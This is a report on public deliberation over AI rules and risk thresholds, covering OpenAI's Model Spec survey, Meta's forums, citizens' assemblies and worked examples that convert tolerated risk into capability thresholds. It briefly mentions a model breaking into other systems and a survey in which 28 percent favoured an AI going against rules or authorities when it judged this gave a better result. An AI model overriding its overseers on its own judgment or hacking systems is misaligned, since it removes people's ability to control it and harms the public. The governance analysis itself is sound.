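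The international group was not representative. About half of its members lived in the UK, half worked in or around AI, and roughly 65 percent were men. The project also had no "robust decision-making end point" of the kind Taiwan's parliament had traditionally provided for vTaiwan's work. Devine and colleagues concluded that future deliberations must connect clearly to outcomes that participants care about.

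OpenAI responded to the grants mainly by setting up a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape its models.

### Testing OpenAI's rules for its models

The team's largest published exercise concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All participants had to be able to read English. They each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices, but did not read the rules themselves.

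OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings matched participants' rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the written rules matched participants' views, because the model had also learned from data about human preferences.

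OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model suggested changes to the rules and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The automated method missed that people wanted the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The researcher noticed this, but a researcher could not read every response if a million people took part.

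OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. They considered dangers that participants could not have weighed, such as whether a more permissive rule could enable large-scale manipulation. This is a fair reason to depart from the survey, since someone comparing four answers to one question has no reason to think about a million users asking it. But OpenAI did not ask participants to review its final wording, so they could not correct any misreading of what they wanted. It also said it would be less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority, which apply across its whole platform.

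The exercise led to changes in the Model Spec, and OpenAI published the data for others to analyse. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment. The survey did not ask about the Preparedness Framework, but people could judge a rule for accepting risk in much the same way, by comparing the decisions it would lead to in several imagined cases.

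### Meta's Community Forums

Meta gives participants more time to learn and discuss than the other two companies do. It works with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which uses deliberative polling. A representative sample answers a survey, reads briefing material, talks in groups of eight to ten, questions experts, and then answers the survey again. The change between the surveys shows how information and discussion affected people's views. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) reports that some answers shifted by as much as 20.5 percent in the 2023 forum on generative AI.

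| Forum | Participants | Main question | Product decisions Meta links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | What principles should guide chatbots? | User notifications, an approach to chatbot memory and a more neutral default style |
| October 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How personal and proactive should AI agents be? | None named |
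| November 2025, with five other companies | 503 in India and the US | How should people use AI agents? | None named |

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants in the first forum overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use past conversations as long as people know about it, and that this informed the company's strategy. Meta had commercial reasons to want personalised chatbots anyway, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the forum made. A recommendation that cost the company money would be a better test. The effect of an earlier forum on bullying in virtual worlds is clearer, since Meta says it played a direct role in the company's adding an automatic muting tool.

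After the 2024 forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* announced that Meta would disclose more about how it used the results, and that the lab would call participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them what had happened. More than a year later, Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes the findings as a "helpful perspective" but does not name any change that resulted from them.

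The 2025 forum on agents brought in Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. Participants were judging acceptable risk to the person using the agent, so a company can learn little from their views about how much danger from a model capable of hacking it may impose on people who never use its products.

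Meta held another forum that month, on wearable devices, and asked 550 people in India and the United States who should decide the rules for the technology. It has therefore been willing to ask the public who should set the rules, though not for frontier models. Meta considers a topic suitable for a forum if it is important to society, involves difficult trade-offs and has several possible solutions that go beyond a single product. The question of how much catastrophic risk a company may take meets all these conditions.

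#### Plans for 2026

Meta's list of forums, updated in June 2026, ends with the two from November 2025. The Stanford lab announced a second industry-wide forum for later in 2026, with more companies and a broader discussion of agents. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* said its Global Dialogues, which collect views on AI from people around the world, would become a permanent programme that year. In earlier rounds, 28 percent of participants thought an AI should go against existing rules or authorities when it worked out that this would give a better result. The project says Meta and Cohere were among the organisations that used its findings to question their assumptions and decide what to test. That could bring public opinion into safety evaluations, but the companies still decide how to use it.

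### Why the companies started with model behaviour

OpenAI limited its 2023 grants to model behaviour because it could test the results by changing a model to follow a recommendation and comparing it with the original version. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's Constitutional AI as a promising place to begin because its written principles gave the public a direct way to steer a model. Meta's Clegg (2023), in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, argued that companies already put values into their models and that these values should reflect different viewpoints from across society.

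These were good reasons for a first experiment. Most people can judge a chatbot's answer without knowing any virology, and a company can correct a bad rule about tone in the next version. Nobody can test a threshold for catastrophic risk in the same way, because a mistake might be irreversible. Companies may also have wanted to avoid product delays, though they don't give this as a reason. A stricter threshold might delay a product, which a rule about how a chatbot discusses politics rarely does.

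The argument has become less persuasive over time. OpenAI presented the grants as a first step towards democratic oversight of far more powerful systems, and wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful ones "must have strong public oversight". The company later rated Astra's hacking ability Critical, then cleared it for release in September 2026 without any public process.

### DemocracyNext's criticism

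Claudia Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. In a speech summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she criticised the company exercises, saying that the companies set the agenda and often exclude key questions, that the public's input doesn't bind them, and that the processes fall short of established democratic standards. She asked whether deliberation can ever be genuine oversight when the organisations it is supposed to govern commission it, or whether it is a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

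The record mostly supports her first point. Participants could write their own statements in several exercises, and the Chatham House team let them set priorities for AI governance, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta kept their own safety thresholds off the agenda. The second point is also right. The company exercises are at level 1 on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues propose, where a company chooses the question and interprets the answer as it likes. OpenAI did change its Model Spec in response to public input, but participants had no means of requiring it to do so.

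She objects to online-only formats, narrow samples, the exclusion of people who know little about AI, and unclear results, but these objections apply to some of the processes more than others. Anthropic's screening clearly excluded people who knew little about AI. Meta does better on this point because it gives participants background material and, where they need it, internet access and childcare. Academics and civil society groups also checked whether the briefing material for the 2025 forum on agents was balanced.

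Meta's forums still take place online, with an AI moderator. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues warn in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (2026) that AI moderators can weaken a discussion if they decide who speaks and enforce rigid time limits regardless of context or emotion. The researchers see more value in software that transcribes the conversation so that a human facilitator can concentrate on the group. This would be difficult at scale, because a forum the size of Meta's in 2023 would need people to moderate at least 155 groups of ten, in several languages.

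Chwalisz nevertheless calls the company experiments "important building blocks". She objects mainly to companies commissioning them, a problem that better software or a larger sample would not fix. A company could keep the methods and let an independent body choose the questions, including ones the company would rather not ask.

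## Citizens' assemblies organised outside the companies

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who learn about a question, discuss it and make recommendations. Since 2023, universities and civil society groups have held several on AI without a company choosing the questions. Members have mostly discussed uses such as health care, work and face recognition. To set a threshold for frontier AI, an assembly would have to decide how large a chance of catastrophe society should tolerate, and in return for which benefits.

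### The American and British panels of 2023

In October 2023, Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University and the Center for New Democratic Processes held the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) calls it the country's first national public assembly on AI governance. The organisers randomly selected 40 adults from 21 states, with views from across the political spectrum. The participants met by video over eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists. According to George Washington University, the organisers paid the participants for their time.

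"High risk" here referred to AI systems that use people's search histories, health records, faces or administrative data. Members saw the value of AI in medical diagnosis and public safety, but worried about wrong diagnoses, lost privacy and discrimination. They held users responsible for misuse, but more of them thought developers and the organisations deploying a system should be held responsible for the harm it causes. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who was accountable. That conclusion also applies to frontier AI, where a company usually judges its own compliance.

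The team presented its results in Washington that December at an event hosted by the think tank Brookings. Two months later, Zhang urged federal agencies to use assemblies when making AI rules, and urged public funders to pay for the assemblies to keep them independent of corporate interests. Zhang does not report any official response to the assembly's conclusions.

Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, organised the UK People's Panel on AI around the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The panel's 12 members spent more than 15 hours learning and more than eight deliberating, and they made seven recommendations. A panel this small is a poor guide to how the whole country would vote, but its members' reasons can still be useful because people who have studied a subject may raise objections that officials have missed.

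### Assemblies since 2025

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that the centre, part of a Swiss technical university, organised with the University of Geneva in French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who completed a questionnaire, 177 offered to attend all four days. The organisers selected 40 of them by a weighted lottery that balanced age, sex, education and political views.

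The members made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, ethical legislation, action against cybercrime and labels for human-made work. They also wanted to limit AI's ability to make decisions on its own, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". A regulator could build on that principle, but would still have to decide how much autonomy to allow.

The assembly's members presented their proposals "in the hope that they will be well received". Organisers outside government can choose the questions freely, but they can't require an authority to respond. The organisers may also have their own interests. One of the proposals was long-term funding for research, which could benefit an institution like the one that ran the assembly.

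A public authority can convene a panel itself. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* covers a panel on democracy, not AI, that held its third and final session in November 2026. In Scotland, a 2026 report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent, properly funded assembly on AI. A permanent body could return to a question as models improve and check what the government had done with its earlier advice.

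### Worry is different from tolerance

Surveys of how worried people are about AI, or how likely they think a disaster is, don't show how much risk people would accept. The 2023 ranking of concerns that OpenAI took part in has the same limit.

Of the 734 people who responded to the Swiss organisers' survey, 81 percent were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses of AI such as hacking, and 63 percent about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. Only 6 percent thought technology companies should bear the main responsibility for governing AI, while 31 percent chose the Swiss government and 27 percent didn't know. About one in ten of the people invited responded, and the organisers think the technical subject may have put others off.

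*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after a talk and a two-sided conversation. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. People who choose to attend such a talk are a poor sample of the public, but the result shows how far a single event can move people's estimates.

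Someone who puts the risk at 70 percent might tolerate almost no risk, or might accept a high one because they expect AI to cure diseases. To measure tolerance, a survey would have to specify a harm, a period and a benefit. It could ask, for example, for the highest yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack killing 1,000 people that respondents would accept in return for faster medical research. Few people have an answer ready, which is a good reason to let respondents discuss the question before they answer.

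Regulators in other industries have mostly avoided asking the public how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found that they mainly set limits by looking at the risks people already take, such as driving, by copying another industry, or by weighing costs against benefits. Each method is awkward to apply to AI. People can't opt out of an engineered epidemic the way they can choose not to drive. Maritime regulators have used company revenue to estimate an industry's benefits, which would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

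### Which decisions suit an assembly

One proposal divides decisions among assemblies, experts and officials according to the kind of judgment each decision needs. Before a crisis, an assembly decides what society values and how much risk it will bear. When something goes wrong, experts diagnose the fault, because they have specialised knowledge and can work quickly with dangerous information. Officials choose the emergency response within limits an assembly helped set in advance. Afterwards, an assembly reviews whether the officials stayed within those limits.

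Under this division, an assembly could have decided months in advance how much added danger to the public was acceptable and whether a company could restart training without outside approval. Later, it could have asked whether OpenAI's 25 days of work met those conditions, but it would not have tried to work out how good OpenAI's Astra was at hacking.

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate is a partial precedent. Its members received a target for cutting emissions and proposed policies to meet it. For frontier AI, the citizens would choose the target and experts would work out how to meet it, so the citizens would handle less technical detail but face a harder moral choice.

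### From a tolerated risk to a capability threshold

An assembly would set a risk threshold, but testers need a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues propose that experts convert one into the other by building a risk model that traces how a capability could lead to harm, then using it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold. The researchers think companies currently focus on whether a model could cause great harm and neglect how likely that harm is, which can make a capability threshold stricter than necessary.

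The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an assembly decides that AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Experts estimate that five groups make a serious attempt each year, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of a successful attack is therefore about 0.5 percent, and the assembly would allow AI to raise it to about 0.6 percent. Dividing the allowed increase equally among the five attempts gives 0.02 percentage points each, so a model may raise a group's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, an increase of one fifth.

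Testers can't measure such small chances directly, but they can study the stages of an attack. Koessler and colleagues list ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They suggest giving each stage to a different assessor, which makes it harder for a company to steer the overall estimate. If a group has a 25 percent chance of success at each of the five stages, its overall chance is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 percent. A model uses up the whole allowance if it raises the chance to 30 percent at one stage or to 26 percent at all five.

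The capability threshold could then be a rise in novices' success rate at any one stage from 25 to 30 percent. But a trial would need about 1,250 groups with the model and 1,250 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, far more than developers can include in laboratory studies. A cautious limit can therefore require detecting a rise too small for any practical test, and experts would have to rely on indirect evidence and a safety margin.

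#### How uncertain estimates move the threshold

In every row below, the assembly's limit is still 0.1 percentage points a year. Only the experts' invented estimates change.

| Serious attempts per year | Chance of success without the model | Highest chance allowed with it | Allowed increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.12% | One fifth |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | Double |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.105% | One twentieth |
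| 5 | 0.01% | 0.03% | Triple |

Nobody knows the real figures well. Companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence on who might attempt an attack. A company working alone would have to guess the number of attempted attacks, and a low guess would give it a more lenient threshold.

A model might also encourage more people to try. In the first row, a sixth group with the same 0.1 percent chance would use up the whole allowance, even if the model gave no one useful help.

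Safeguards have the opposite effect. If they stop nine in ten groups from getting the model's help, the model can raise the remaining group's chance to 0.3 percent without exceeding the limit, so the company could release a much more capable model. But if the safeguards actually stop only eight in ten, the added risk is twice what the assembly allowed.

#### What else the assembly would have to specify

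An assembly would need to choose the baseline as well as the number. If each new model may add 0.1 percentage points to the risk from earlier models, ten successive models can add a full point, tripling the yearly chance in the example from 0.5 to 1.5 percent. Measuring every model against a world without AI would prevent this accumulation.

It would also have to decide which harms share a limit. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch, then later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. Separate limits add up, so three AI limits of 0.1 points each, for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, would allow about 0.3 points in total.

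Given the uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded a limit might have to notify a regulator or pay for deeper outside testing, and the regulator could have a veto. An assembly that agreed on the extremes but not on a single number could set two limits. The UK's nuclear regulator, for example, considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Under a common approach, an operator must keep reducing risks between two such limits until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

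### Expertise

One objection is that ordinary people don't understand the technology. Nearly all members of the US assembly said afterwards that they could explain what AI is and does, but people often overrate their own understanding, and explaining AI is much easier than weighing a one-in-a-million chance.

Experts have not settled on an acceptable level of risk either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. British authorities accepted 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities accepted 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels, a limit 100,000 times stricter. Some of the gap may come from differences between the activities, but much of it probably reflects how cautious each authority wanted to be, which is not a technical question.

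The Harvard result, in which one event raised the median estimate of risk by 20 points, suggests a more serious problem, which is that whoever chooses an assembly's speakers can strongly influence its answer. Organisers can let opposing experts choose speakers and can publish the briefing material. They could also run two assemblies with different speakers and compare the limits they reach. If the limits were far apart, neither set would deserve much weight.

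### Speed and secrecy

An assembly is too slow to respond to a model that is already breaking into other systems. The Swiss assembly met for only four days, but its final report came out three months later. This delay is a strong argument against asking citizens to make emergency decisions, but it matters much less if they set limits beforehand. The limit on harm can stay the same for years while experts revise the capability threshold as their estimates change.

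An assembly doesn't need to know how to make a pathogen to decide how much risk of an epidemic is acceptable, but it would need secret evidence to judge whether a company had stayed within that limit. Evaluators with full access could tell members whether the company had complied and how certain the evaluators were. The members would then depend on people whose work they couldn't check, as readers of METR's redacted review of Anthropic already do.

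### Sample size and self-selection

Suppose 60 percent of a country's adults would support a particular limit after learning about it. A random panel of 12 would, by chance, fail to produce a majority for that limit about a third of the time. A panel of 40 would fail about one time in eight, and a panel of 150 about one time in a hundred. Forty people are enough for a good discussion, but a government that wanted to rely on their vote should hold several assemblies or a larger one.

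A larger assembly doesn't help if the people who volunteer are unusual. In Switzerland, only 2.5 percent of the people invited volunteered. About 49 percent of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44 percent of all survey respondents. The weighted lottery lowered that share to 37.5 percent in the final group, but organisers can't correct for traits they don't measure, such as a strong prior interest in AI.

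AI tools could let tens of thousands of people contribute. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, sees promise in this but warns that automated summaries tend to lose unusual views and make people seem to agree more than they do. This matters in decisions about catastrophic risk, where a small group might be the only people to notice that they would bear most of the harm. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether such tools preserve dissent as well as human summarisers do, and would bar public use of those that fail. Public bodies would also need staff who could examine the tools, and most lack such staff.

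### Himmelreich's argument against democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the general call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that many of these decisions don't need democratic legitimation, and that wider participation would duplicate the institutions that already govern companies. He adds that participation takes time and money, which can itself cause injustice, and that the public can overlook moral problems just as experts can. He would instead make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

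Much of the case against public participation is persuasive for decisions such as how a chatbot should phrase an apology, but less so for catastrophic risk, which falls on people who never agreed to it. The objection that assemblies would duplicate regulation is also weaker here, because neither California's law nor the EU's Code of Practice sets an acceptable probability of disaster. An assembly that met every few years to consider only what that probability should be would cost far less than public participation in every design choice.

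Himmelreich could reply that elected legislators should fill the gap, since voters can remove them but can't remove people chosen by lot. That is a good argument against giving an assembly the final decision. But an assembly could recommend a limit to a legislature or regulator, which would have to adopt it or publish its reasons for refusing. This would also make the regulator more democratic, as he wants.

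### A national or a global assembly

A model released in California can help someone plan an attack in Kenya. Koessler and colleagues therefore think an AI risk threshold may have to cover harm anywhere in the world. US nuclear regulators had an easier task because they could count the people within 50 miles of a power plant. A national assembly on frontier AI would set a limit for billions of people who had no chance of being selected as members.

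In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly set the pace of frontier development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would protect it from the countries and companies with the most to lose from a slowdown, but would also leave it without a police force, court or budget of its own. It would need at least the governments that host the leading developers to enforce its decisions.

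The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, working through existing institutions. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. In July 2026, the campaign published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Under its approach, officials would hear from citizens regularly but could still ignore them, so it would rank low on the scale devised by Ovadya and colleagues.

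Global deliberation also has practical problems. The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis used English as its common language, which gave English speakers easier access to information. Its organisers may also have framed the question too much around cutting emissions and too little around adapting to climate change, which matters more to many poorer people. A global assembly on AI could make a similar mistake if it concentrated on extinction and left out the question of who would benefit from AI.

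Alternatively, several countries could put the same question to their own assemblies. Members could deliberate in their own languages, and each government would receive an answer from its own citizens. The answers would probably differ, perhaps as much as British and Swiss limits on industrial accidents do. A cautious country could then keep a model off its market, but this wouldn't protect its people from an attack planned with the model elsewhere.
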